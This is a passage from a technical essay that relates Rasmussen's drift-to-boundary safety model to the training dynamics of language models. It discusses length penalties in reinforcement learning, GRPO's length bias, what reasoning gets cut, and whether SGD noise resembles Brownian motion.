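The mutual effects don't have to be equal if we can weight the two objectives. Suppose a tighter timetable makes it more tempting to skip checks, and skipped checks make a tighter timetable look feasible. If the strengths of both effects are constant, some weighting of the two objectives gives a single quantity that falls as both sides adapt. The weights act like the matrix G in the formula for steepest descent. No such weighting exists for the crew and the inspector, because their effects on each other have opposite signs. With ten actors, one set of ten weights has to fit all 45 pairs.

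An organisation is therefore more like a game than like training on a single loss. Rasmussen mapped conflicts in shipping, based on accidents to supertankers and ferries. Competition had weakened the underwriters and national administrations that were supposed to restrain shipowners, and the owners influenced the classification societies that certify ships. He concluded that when decision-makers each adapt to their own commercial stresses, the result will very likely not match what safety requires overall.

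Such a system could still migrate, because the pushes on it can keep a steady direction without being the gradient of any function. Any result that requires such a function, like the claim that the process settles near its minimum, would need further argument to apply here.

Some learners are games too. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces imitations of the data while a second learns to distinguish them from real data. When Balduzzi and colleagues trained such a pair on data with 16 clusters, ordinary simultaneous descent produced only some of the clusters and later jumped between them, which they compare to the circling above. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) separates the behaviour of any such game into two components. One is related to descent on a single function, and the other to motion that conserves a quantity, as the circle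 conserves distance from the origin. Doing this for an organisation would require first writing down everyone's objective.

### Does work cost a network anything?

A natural measure of a language model's work is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it writes before it finishes answering. Each token takes another pass through the network, and the company running the model pays for the computing. But that cost doesn't affect the parameters unless somebody includes it in the loss. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, the expected reward is the same for ten tokens as for ten thousand, provided they lead to the right answer equally often.

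Work can therefore increase during training, as it did in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The reward had no term for length. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's responses became steadily longer, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition, the AIME, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that the model checked its work more and tried more alternative approaches. Longer reasoning led to more correct answers, so the reward gradient favored more work. Unlike a crew paid only by the number of successful crossings, this learner had no reason to prefer the easier of two equally successful routines.

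Reward may not account for all of the lengthening. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the growth in such runs to the training objective of a method called GRPO. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, calculates how far each one's reward is above or below the group average, and makes its tokens more or less probable accordingly. In the form the paper analyses, GRPO also divides each response's contribution by the response's length.

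If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages each token of the long answer less, so wrong answers tend to get longer. The effect is reversed for correct answers, because training reinforces each token of the short ones more.

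Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with a second one that weights questions unevenly, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with each version on competition mathematics questions. In both runs, responses lengthened as reward rose. With GRPO, they kept lengthening after reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this and also made wrong answers substantially shorter in later tests. Part of the growth was therefore extra work that earned reward, and the rest came from the formula. It is unclear how much each contributed in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because Liu and colleagues did not retrain that model and the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not show the division by length.

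Liu and colleagues list five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method, and all five contain the same division. They suspect that programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, where every stretch of text has the same length and the division is harmless. A learner can thus be under a pressure on effort that nobody chose. Here the pressure encouraged longer wrong answers, the opposite of what an effort gradient would do.

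Training usually limits response length even when the reward doesn't penalise it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, notes that a response cut off at the maximum length gets no reward even if its reasoning was sound. This limit resembles Rasmussen's boundary to unacceptable work load more than his effort gradient. An extra token carries no penalty far below the limit, but near it response lengths vary enough that some responses exceed it and get no reward, so shorter ones start to get a higher reward on average. When DeepSeek doubled the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both response length and performance jumped.

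### A price on every token

Developers can create something like an effort gradient by subtracting a small amount, λ (lambda), from the reward for every token. The slope of the reward then has a component that favours less writing in every situation. This is still a cost gradient in origin, because developers add the penalty to save computing time and to keep users from waiting. But the penalty is the same for every token, so the learner has to find out from its own trials which tokens it can leave out without losing reward.

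Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, each token carries a penalty of λ, and the model can use 400 tokens on a check that raises its accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95. The check adds 0.05 to the expected reward and 400λ to the penalty, so the model gets a higher expected net reward by skipping it when λ exceeds 0.05/400 = 0.000125 per token.

That threshold changes as the model learns. If further training improves its first attempts until the check adds only 0.01, the threshold falls to 0.000025, and a penalty that was previously too small to remove the check now removes it. The threshold also depends on the question, so a policy could keep the check for hard questions and drop it for easy ones. If a check protects something the reward does not measure, its threshold is zero, so any penalty makes the check worth dropping.

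*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a case in which the penalty for length was far too high. The experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 per token. By step 50, the average response to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. The average reward still rose, from 0.147 (0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4) to 0.209 (0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4), because each token dropped lowered accuracy by about 0.0037 on average but reduced the penalty by 0.005.

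The same calculation gives the opposite result on MultiArith, an easier set of problems. Accuracy fell from 97.8 to 83.9 percent as responses shrank from 41.3 to 17.7 tokens, so the net figure fell from 0.772 to 0.751. The model had cut working that improved accuracy enough to justify its length. It likely did so because the same parameters govern its answers to both kinds of problem, so a habit that raised the net figure on one carried over to the other.

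*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a far gentler penalty. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, and only the part of a response beyond a target length was penalized, because a plain penalty measured from the target would become a bonus for very short responses. The per-token penalty rose during training while the average response was above the target and fell once it was below. For one of the models, the starting penalty works out at about 0.000008 per token if we count the gap between a right and a wrong answer as 1. That is a fifteenth of the threshold in the invented example and a six-hundredth of the penalty in the Llama experiment.

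| Experiment | Penalty | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Selective Latent Thinking*, Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.005 per token | 78.4 → 29.4 | 53.9 → 35.6 |
| Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, four mathematics tests | Beyond 4,000 tokens | 15,727 → 5,873 | 33.1 → 33.9 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, same tests | Beyond 12,000 tokens | 19,553 → 14,428 | 75.5 → 74.6 |
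| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, same tests | Beyond 8,000 tokens | 19,553 → 12,042 | 75.5 → 70.1 |

The smaller of the two models that Li and colleagues trained ended up writing nearly two thirds less, with no loss of accuracy. Its average score on two tests outside mathematics rose from 18.0 to 21.2 percent. The score may have risen because fewer responses reached the 32,768-token limit, but the experiment does not isolate that effect.

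With the larger model, the second cut in response length lowered the score much more per token than the first. The 12,000-token target removed about 5,100 tokens per response and lowered the score by roughly 0.2 percentage points per thousand tokens removed. Going on to the 8,000-token target removed about 2,400 more, and the score fell by about 1.9 points per thousand. The two runs also differed in how fast the penalty adapted, so the target may not explain the whole difference. But a fixed penalty gave almost the same score at 8,000 tokens (69.9 percent), which suggests that the target matters more than how it is enforced.

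A similar pattern appears within single runs. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked the correlation between the length of a response and its correctness under two kinds of length penalty. Early in training, shorter responses were more often correct, so the model could shorten its work safely. That correlation weakened as training continued, and the penalties began to remove reasoning that the model needed. A stronger penalty shortened responses faster but gave a worse trade-off between length and accuracy. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that when the penalty is too large, accuracy can collapse once responses become shorter than the model needs.

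Whether the pressure to shorten responses ever stops depends on the form of the penalty. If the penalty applies only to excess length, a response within the target receives none. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) lists another common form, which scales the penalty between the shortest and longest responses sampled for the same question. The longest response then receives the full penalty whether the group ranges from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens or from 100 to 200. Each extra token is penalised ten times as heavily in the second group, so the penalty per token rises as the model's responses get shorter.

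Clipping makes the incentives even less obvious. Li and colleagues limit the total reward to the range from −1 to 1, so it is not always the sum of its two parts. A wrong answer already scores −1, so the length penalty lowers the reward only for correct answers.

### What gets cut

These results show that the models did less work, but not necessarily that they worked less carefully. Li and colleagues counted words such as "recheck", "re-evaluate" and "wait" in the smaller model's answers to competition problems. The count fell from 9.38 to 3.69 per response, which they interpret as the removal of redundant self-checking. Responses also became shorter, from about 16,900 tokens to 6,200, so the number of such words per thousand tokens stayed close to 0.6. The model seems to have cut its checking roughly in proportion to everything else. Word counts cannot show whether the lost checks would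 have caught any errors.

Many of them probably would not have. *ELAIPBench* (2025), a test of how well models understand AI research papers, found that about half of the text in the reasoning models' chains of thought was self-verification. Much of it restated the question and started again to no effect, and the model with the longest chains had the lowest accuracy. *Correct, Concise and Complete* reports that an adaptive length penalty reduced redundant verification with minimal loss of accuracy, including on tasks outside the mathematics used in training. Liu and colleagues found that self-reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

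Most of these experiments, however, reward and measure accuracy. The zero threshold for unmeasured checks suggests looking at what else a chain of thought might protect. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) shortened models' reasoning by various methods, then tested the models' safety, resistance to making things up and performance across languages. They found frequent declines, and which of these qualities declined depended on the method. A version they trained with trustworthiness in view shortened reasoning by 19.3 percent with a substantially smaller loss, so at least some of the damage is avoidable. Because the study covers several kinds of shortening method, it doesn't show how much damage a per-token penalty alone would do.

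There is also evidence that shorter reasoning can be safer. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) limited how long three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 model could reason about harmful requests. On one set of requests, the attack success rate fell almost steadily as the limit dropped from 1,024 tokens to fewer than ten, and was lowest with reasoning switched off. On a second set, it stayed high down to 32 tokens and dropped only at extremely short lengths or with no reasoning.

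This experiment imposed the limit on trained models without changing their parameters, so it cannot show what a model learns to leave out under a penalty. It does undermine the assumption that a longer chain of thought provides a larger safety margin. A ferry crew that skips a check loses a defence, but some of what a language model writes before answering may help it comply with a request it should refuse.

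Developers can put safety and brevity into the same reward, as *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) does, using a separate model to score safety. The slopes then add as before. A check that improves the safety score has a threshold above zero, and that threshold depends on the weights the developers choose.

### Impatience, small weights and easy discoveries

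Many reinforcement learning methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps in the future by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is slightly below 1. If every token counts as a step, the 400-token check increases the expected return only if 0.95γ⁴⁰⁰ is greater than 0.90, which requires γ above about 0.999865. With γ = 0.999, answering after the check is worth about 0.64, compared with 0.90 for answering without it.

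Discounting is closer to impatience than to a dislike of work. If an agent could run its check in parallel with its other work, the check would cause no delay, so discounting would not count against it, however much computing it used. Discounting and a per-token penalty also respond differently to the size of the reward. If the reward for a correct answer rises from 1 to 10, the per-token penalty needed to make the check not worthwhile rises tenfold, but the critical discount factor stays the same, because discounting shrinks the whole reward in proportion. When the delayed outcome is a penalty, discounting favours putting it off, even where that takes more work. Discounting often doesn't apply to language models, since the objective that Liu and colleagues set out adds up rewards without it.

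Weight decay pulls every parameter toward zero, but this doesn't reduce the amount of computation, because a network performs the same multiplications with small weights as with large ones. Engineers can apply weight decay by adding (c/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and c is a small constant. The gradient of this term is always exactly cθ. Moving the two-weight network described earlier from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) reduces the sum of squares from 100.01 to 2 and leaves every output unchanged.

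When weight decay changes behaviour, it does not necessarily reduce work. Suppose a policy performs a check with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Weight decay pulls θ toward 0, and so p toward one half. This makes a policy that checks 90 percent of the time check less, and one that checks 10 percent of the time check more. Other preferences for simple solutions can also either increase or reduce work. For example, "always check" is a simpler rule than "check when the question is hard", but it takes more work.

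Ease of discovery is closer to how Rasmussen's workers learn what is easier. Policy-gradient learners are slow to adopt what they seldom try, as the earlier shortcut example showed, and a routine with few steps is often easier to find by chance. Suppose the policy takes each required step with probability 0.3, and a careful routine requires five steps while a shortcut requires one. The policy then completes the careful routine in 0.24 percent of attempts and the shortcut in 30 percent. In a group of 16 samples per question, the number DeepSeek used, the shortcut almost certainly appears at least once, while the careful routine has about a 4 percent chance of appearing. Liu and colleagues point out that if a model never samples a correct response, training gets no reward signal to improve it.

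This gives short routines a head start but no lasting advantage in reward. If the careful routine earns more, the slope favours it once the policy has found it. The short routine is also not always the easiest to find. A language model has already learned from a large body of text before reinforcement learning starts, and that text determines what it is likely to try. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek-R1-Zero started, and found that it already produced a fair amount of self-reflection, so checking its own work was easy for it to discover.

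The opposite happened in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), where models labelled material whose correct label is partly a matter of judgement. Direct guessing improved faster during training than reasoning before answering, and after about 70 steps the average response length fell sharply toward zero. The paper calls this "reasoning collapse" and looks for ways to keep the model reasoning. It attributes the collapse to the policy learning that a direct guess earns at least as much reward with a fraction of the tokens.

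If guessing received more reward than reasoning, the ordinary slope of the reward explains the collapse in length without a separate pull toward less effort. That may well be what happened, because the same paper found that making commercial models reason at length lowered their scores on most of these tasks. If guessing received only the same reward, the exact gradient would favor neither, and the collapse would need another cause, such as an update rule that reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones.

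## Is the noise in training Brownian motion?

The noise is Brownian in one training method, because engineers add Brownian noise on purpose. In ordinary SGD, Brownian motion is an approximation that works best near a minimum and with small steps. Reinforcement learning resembles the physics less, because the learner also uses random variation to find the slope. These differences matter because the formulas for how long a particle takes to reach a boundary all assume a particular kind of noise.

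### Brownian motion and Langevin dynamics

A walker tosses a coin every h seconds and moves √h to the right for heads or to the left for tails. Each move has variance h. There are t/h moves in time t, and the variances of independent moves add, so the walker's position at time t has variance t whatever h is. As h shrinks toward zero, the path becomes Brownian motion, W. Its movements over separate stretches of time are independent, each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance equal to the length of the stretch, and the path has no jumps. The typical distance from the starting point grows as √t, so it takes four times as long to get twice as far.

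Langevin dynamics adds a slope:

dx = −∇L(x) dt + σ dW

In a short time dt, the drift term moves the point downhill by the slope times dt, and the noise adds a random displacement with variance σ² dt. The noise strength σ is the same everywhere and in every direction.

The point never comes to rest, but in the long run the probability p(x) of finding it near each position stops changing. In one dimension, the slope carries probability to the right at the rate −L′p. The noise spreads it from crowded places to empty ones at the rate −(σ²/2)p′. In the long run the two flows cancel, so (σ²/2)p′ = −L′p. Dividing by p shows that the slope of log p is −2L′/σ², and therefore

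p(x) ∝ exp(−2L(x)/σ²)

This stationary distribution has the same form in any number of dimensions. *Avoiding Unsafe Sets When Training with Langevin Dynamics* (Oberman, 2026) uses it to bound the probability that training is in an unsafe set. If σ² = 1, a position is about 400 (e⁶) times less likely than one whose loss is lower by 3. Halving σ² raises that factor to about 160,000.

The formula describes the long run. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the number of steps needed to get there often grows exponentially with the number of parameters. No real training run lasts that long, so the formula is more plausible near a single minimum than across the whole landscape.

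### Noise added on purpose

The closest match to this equation is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed in 2011. It adds a fresh standard Gaussian draw z to every parameter at every step:

θ ← θ − ηg + σ√η z

This algorithm matches the Langevin equation exactly only as the learning rate approaches zero, although Oberman describes the match as exact. In the earlier example with waits of 2, 4 and 9 minutes, the slope is 2(θ − 5), and the equation with σ = 1 gives θ a long-run variance of 0.25. If the computer uses all three records at each step, the algorithm gives a long-run variance of 0.278 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.253 at 0.01.

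Using one random record per step adds the batch error. The slopes on the three records have a variance of 34.7, so the batch error adds 34.7η² to the variance of each step, while the added noise adds η. The batch error therefore contributes more than three times as much variance as the added noise at a learning rate of 0.1, but only 3.5 percent as much at 0.001. The method needs small steps, but smaller steps explore more slowly, as Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) note in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*.

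Developers do not normally add such noise, but some researchers do. In *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, the experimenters added Gaussian noise after each step of AdamW, a common optimiser. AdamW rescales the slope for each parameter, so even this method does not follow the plain Langevin equation.

### The noise level of SGD

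In plain SGD all the noise comes from the batches. Suppose the slope on one record differs from the full slope by a random error with variance s². Averaging B independent draws divides that variance by B. The update multiplies the error by η, so each update moves the parameter at random with variance η²s²/B. For the drift term to be −∇L dt, one unit of time must contain 1/η updates, and the variance per unit of time is

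σ² = ηs²/B

Doubling the batch size halves the noise variance, as does halving the learning rate. Doubling both leaves it unchanged, which is why engineers often raise the learning rate in proportion when they enlarge the batch. With many parameters, s² becomes a matrix Σ(θ) that records how the errors vary together, and the equation becomes

dθ = −∇L dt + √(η/B) Σ(θ)^½ dW

*Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) derives the same form from the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent draws with finite variance are nearly Gaussian. These formulas assume that a record can appear twice in a batch. For batches without repeats, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) multiply the noise variance by a further factor of 1 − B/N in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, where N is the number of records, so a batch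 of all the records has no noise.

For the waiting times, with one record per batch and a learning rate of 0.1, σ² is 3.47 and the equation predicts a long-run variance of 0.87 for θ. The true variance is 0.96. Using two records per batch halves both variances. At a learning rate of 0.5 the equation is a poor approximation, because each update sets θ equal to the record drawn, which is 2, 4 or 9. The true variance is then 8.67, while the equation predicts a bell curve with half that variance. At a learning rate of 1 the true variance grows without limit, but the equation still predicts 8.67.

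Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, trace this discrepancy to a missing term that depends on the squared slope and is of the same order in η as the noise term that the Langevin form keeps. They suggest treating each batch as having its own loss surface, on which SGD takes an ordinary downhill step. The waiting-time example has three such surfaces, with their lowest points at 2, 4 and 9. They started 50 runs of a language model with 6.6 million parameters from the same point and measured how far the runs spread along the 20 directions in which the loss curved most sharply. The Langevin equation underestimated the spread, and the gap grew with the learning rate, while their own formula kept fitting. Their analysis applies near a point where the average slope is zero, and they accept the Langevin approximation in the limit of very small steps.

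Whether θ crosses a boundary depends more on its extremes than on its variance. At a learning rate of 0.1, each new θ is a weighted average of the old one and a record, so a run that starts between 2 and 9 never leaves that range. Under the Langevin equation, θ exceeds 9 about once in 100,000 observations. If the unsafe set began at 9.5, a Langevin particle would eventually enter it but SGD never would, although their variances differ by only a tenth.

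### When is the approximation good enough?

Mandt and colleagues assume that the batch errors are Gaussian, that their covariance hardly changes as the parameters move, that the steps are small, and that the loss is close to quadratic around the minimum. They divide training into an early search, a fairly direct approach to a minimum, and a final phase of jitter around it. Their assumptions often fail in the early search. This is a problem for the comparison with migration, because Rasmussen was describing movement toward the boundary rather than jitter around a point already reached.

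*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018), by Li, Tai and E, following their 2017 paper, proves that the equation approximates SGD in the weak sense. The two need not follow the same path, but averages of smooth quantities over many runs agree to within Cη over a fixed stretch of time. In *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (2021), Li, Malladi and Arora object that the proof requires an unrealistically small learning rate. The guarantee is also of little use for rare events. If Cη is 0.001, it cannot distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in ten thousand.

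Li, Malladi and Arora looked for a way to test the equation at realistic learning rates. Simulating it directly requires computing the full slope and the noise covariance at every tiny step. Their method instead divides each step into l smaller ones and combines the slopes from two independent batches, with weights that add up to 1 but multiply the noise variance by l. As l increases, the path provably approaches the equation's path. If the results change with l, the equation describes the original SGD poorly.

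Li, Malladi and Arora tried this on a network that classifies small photographs. The simulation matched SGD with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, but settled on a different path with batches of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4. Both settings have the same η/B and so the same equation, which means the noise scale alone cannot show whether the equation applies. For networks with normalisation layers, which include most popular designs, they derive a necessary condition for it to apply: once training has levelled off, the variance of the batch errors must exceed the squared length of the full slope. Large batches can remove too much noise to meet this condition.

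They also replaced the batch errors with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. The network reached a test accuracy of 89.3 percent, compared with 89.4 percent for SGD and 75.5 percent for gradient descent without noise. The exact shape of the noise distribution made almost no difference to accuracy in that experiment. But accuracy is an average over many images, and it doesn't measure how often a run makes an unusual excursion.

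Theorists still use the simple equation. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses it, assuming Brownian noise that is equal in all directions. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) conjectures that, on the estimation problem it studies, SGD with one record per batch behaves roughly like Langevin dynamics at learning rates where noise outweighs slope.

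### Noise that differs by direction

The assumption of equal noise in all directions is the least realistic. Chaudhari and Soatto measured the covariance of the batch errors in three image-classifying networks and found that its rank was between 0.3 and 2 percent of the number of parameters, so at a given point the noise pushed the network in only a small share of the possible directions. They prove, given some assumptions about the steady state, that the long-run distribution follows the loss only if the noise is equal in every direction. Otherwise SGD is most likely to be found near the low points of a different function, and its most likely paths form closed loops.

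A two-parameter example shows where the loops come from. Suppose the loss is ½(x² + 4y²) and every random push acts along the diagonal x = y. A push takes the point from the origin to (1, 1). Gradient descent then shrinks y much faster than x, so when x has fallen to 0.5, y is already about 0.06. The point therefore returns along a curve beneath the diagonal, completing a clockwise loop. A push to (−1, −1) also makes a clockwise loop. Pushes along the other diagonal make anticlockwise loops, and with equal noise in every direction the two kinds cancel. This circling has a different cause from the crew and inspector's, which came from two conflicting objectives.

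Chaudhari and Soatto looked for such loops by training a very small network on shrunken images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data. The path of the network's weights had slow periodic components, and the weights stayed correlated with their earlier values over long intervals. They interpret this as evidence against Brownian motion. They needed an unusually long run to see these patterns, so the patterns may not be noticeable in an ordinary one.

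Ignashin and colleagues found that, in directions where the loss is nearly flat, separate runs kept drifting apart and did not settle into a stationary distribution. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) describes earlier work in which SGD that has reached a valley of equally good minima moves toward the flattest part instead of wandering at random. Suppose the loss is ½a(y)x², so that the valley floor lies along y and a(y) measures how steep the sides are. The slope along y is ½a′(y)x². Noise keeps x² above zero on average, which steadily pushes the parameters toward smaller a, where the valley is wider. Ignashin and colleagues leave out this push because they treat the curvature as fixed, so the two results are compatible. In Rasmussen's model, the gradients set the direction and the variation makes the movement irregular, whereas in SGD the noise itself can create a direction.

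### Jumps

Şimşekli and colleagues argued that SGD's path has jumps, which a Brownian path does not. They measured batch errors in networks that classify images and found that large errors were far more common than they would be under a Gaussian distribution. They proposed heavy-tailed distributions with a tail index α. The distribution is Gaussian when α is 2. When α is below 2, the chance of an error larger than x falls only in proportion to x^(−α), and the variance is infinite.

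The tail index α affects how a learner leaves a valley. If the noise is Brownian, the learner has to climb out, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the height of the sides. If the noise has heavy tails, the learner can jump out, so the time depends mainly on the valley's width. Heavy tails also make larger batches less effective at reducing error. At α = 1.5, doubling the batch makes the typical error about 21 percent smaller, compared with 29 percent for Gaussian errors.

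The evidence for this soon came into question. Li, Malladi and Arora proved that the 2019 measurement could classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian. In *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) explain that the measurement was designed for single numbers and can go wrong on vectors. For example, suppose 99 percent of the parameters have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the rest have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 10. When all the errors are pooled, about one in 200 lies more than five pooled standard deviations from zero, compared with fewer than one in a million for a single Gaussian. Malladi and colleagues considered the question open.

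More recent measurements on language models favour heavy tails, but only small models have been tested. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) trained a model with 70 million parameters on 1.4 billion tokens and found noise consistent with an index of about 1.5. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy tails in another small language model, but estimates the index by the disputed 2019 method. It also finds that the size of the noise rose in proportion to the size of the slope, which conflicts with a constant σ. With fixed parameters and a finite set of records, the noise has a maximum size, so infinite variance can only be an approximation over some range of noise sizes.

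Large steps can produce heavy tails in the parameters even when the errors don't look heavy-tailed. In *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024) prove that heavy tails emerge in a continuous-time model of least-squares fitting, depending on the step size. For a discrete-step example, suppose half the records have a loss curvature of 1 and half have 9, all with the same minimum. Each update, for a randomly drawn record, multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η or 1 − 9η. With η = 0.1 the factors are 0.9 and 0.1, so the distance always shrinks. With η = 0.25 they are 0.75 and −1.25. The distance still shrinks in a typical run, but the average squared distance grows by about 6 percent per step because a few runs draw the steep records many times in a row.

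### Adam

Most language models are trained with Adam or a close variant such as AdamW. These methods divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Malladi and colleagues derive an equation with Brownian noise for Adam too, but it has to include Adam's running averages as well as the parameters, and it requires the noise to be much larger than the slope. For RMSprop, a simpler related method, they show that no such equation exists in a basic example where the slope is much larger than the noise.

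Batch size also affects the steps differently. Suppose the full slope is m and the batch error has a much larger standard deviation, s/√B. Dividing by the recent gradient size gives a step with an average length of ηm√B/s and a random part with a standard deviation of about η. Doubling the batch therefore makes the directed part of each step 41 percent longer and leaves the random part unchanged. To keep the same equation, engineers have to raise the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, whereas with plain SGD they raise it in proportion to the batch size itself. Using the SGD formula σ² = ηs²/B would give the wrong noise level for most language models.

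### Batches, actions and the environment

These studies mostly concern learning from fixed records. Reinforcement learning has up to three sources of randomness. The computer samples a batch of situations, such as questions for a language model. The policy then samples actions, which for a language model are tokens. The environment may also add randomness, for instance when a website times out or a human rater is inconsistent. It adds none when a program checks answers to mathematics questions.

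The delivery robot can illustrate how they combine. It chooses each route with probability one half. In town, the short route earns 3 and the long one 1. In the country, both earn 2. Half the deliveries are in each place, and traffic adds or subtracts 2 at random. The variance of the REINFORCE slope estimate splits into three parts:

| Source of randomness | One route per delivery | Ten routes per delivery |
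|---|---|---|
| Which delivery comes up | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Which route the robot takes | 1 | 0.1 |
| Traffic | 1 | 0.1 |

GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, which is like trying ten routes on the same delivery. This reduces the noise from actions and traffic, but reducing the noise from the choice of delivery requires sampling more deliveries.

Engineers can also remove action noise without making the robot's behaviour less varied. If they subtract the average reward, 2, before each update, then in town the short route gives a slope estimate of 1 × 0.5 and the long route gives −1 × −0.5. Both equal 0.5, the true slope. The robot still chooses its route at random, but that choice no longer adds noise to the parameter. The cancellation is exact only because the two routes are equally likely, but it shows that a learner's behaviour can vary without its parameters moving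 at random. In Rasmussen's model, a crew's position on the map is its way of working, so any variation in how it works is also movement on the map.

The action noise also fades as the policy settles. Without the subtraction, its variance in town is 1 when the robot takes the short route half the time and about 0.01 when it does so 99 percent of the time. Langevin noise has the same strength everywhere, but a policy that has nearly settled on one action gets very little noise, even if the action is a poor one. The distribution exp(−2L/σ²) therefore does not describe such a policy.

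### Experiments that reveal the slope

Rasmussen explains the irregular movement in two ways, which correspond to different sources of noise in this list. Changing work conditions resemble the draw of situations and the randomness of the environment, while the experiments mentioned in his figure's caption resemble a policy's sampled actions.

Evolution strategies, a family of methods that vary the parameters themselves, make the connection with experiments clearest. The computer adds a random amount sε to θ, where ε is a standard Gaussian draw and s sets the size of the experiment. It measures the reward R(θ + sε) and repeats this with new draws. To get a slope from the results, write x = θ + sε. The probability density of x is a bell curve centred on θ. When θ increases, the density at a fixed x changes at a rate equal to the density times (x − θ)/s², which is ε/s. The average reward is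 the sum of R(x) times the density over all x, so its slope is

∇E[R(θ + sε)] = E[R(θ + sε) ε]/s

The right-hand side contains only rewards and the sizes of the experiments, so the computer needs no formula for R, as with REINFORCE. The result is the slope of the reward averaged over nearby settings, which is close to the slope of R itself when s is small and R is smooth.

Suppose a learner sets how many minutes a ferry spends on preparation, and the reward is R(x) = −(x − 5)². It starts at θ = 8, where the slope is −6. The estimate from one experiment is

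R(8 + sε) ε/s = −9ε/s − 6ε² − sε³

The averages of ε and ε³ are zero and the average of ε² is 1, so the estimate averages −6, the correct value. But the estimate from a single experiment can be badly wrong. With s = 1, trying 9 minutes earns −16 and gives an estimate of −16, while trying 7 minutes earns −4 and gives +4, which wrongly favors longer preparation. If the computer first subtracts −9, the reward for the present 8 minutes, the estimates become −7 and −5, which both correctly favor shorter preparation.

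A smaller experiment can give a worse estimate. If the reward contains random errors with variance v, they add v/s² to the variance of the estimate, so the learner gets almost no information from a tiny experiment. At s = 0 the learner runs no experiment, so it has no estimate.

The policy gradient works the same way. If a policy chooses an action x from a Gaussian centred on θ, then ∇log π is (x − θ)/s², or ε/s, and the REINFORCE estimate r∇log π is the formula above. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) uses a method between REINFORCE and SGD. It also adds Gaussian variations to the parameters, but it calculates the slope at each varied setting instead of inferring it from rewards.

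In the Langevin equation, a particle still slides downhill when the noise term σ is zero, and gradient descent on the full data also works without noise. But a policy-gradient or evolution-strategy learner that stops varying what it does can no longer detect the slope. Rasmussen's caption fits these learners better than it fits the molecules of a gas. His text supports this reading for the effort gradient, which he expects workers to identify "during the adaptive search". The cost gradient exists whether or not anyone experiments, although a crew may still need trials to find out how to follow it.

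Experiments are a poor way to learn about a rare disaster. Suppose the ferry learner has reached the best setting, 5 minutes, and any preparation under 2 minutes reduces the reward by an extra 1,000. With s = 1, about one experiment in 740 falls below 2 minutes. The exact slope of the average reward includes a push of about 4.4 away from that danger. But if the learner uses 100 experiments for each estimate of the slope, about 87 percent of its estimates contain no such push, and each of the others contains a push of 30 or more.

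## Does following the gradient lead to the safety boundary?

A gradient leads to the safety boundary only if it points at least partly toward it. Let n be an arrow of length 1 that points straight at the boundary, and let p be the sum of the pressures on the operating point. Migration then requires

p · n > 0

where p · n measures how much of the pressure acts in the direction of n. A pressure that acts parallel to the boundary moves the operating point along it and no closer to it, however strong the pressure is.

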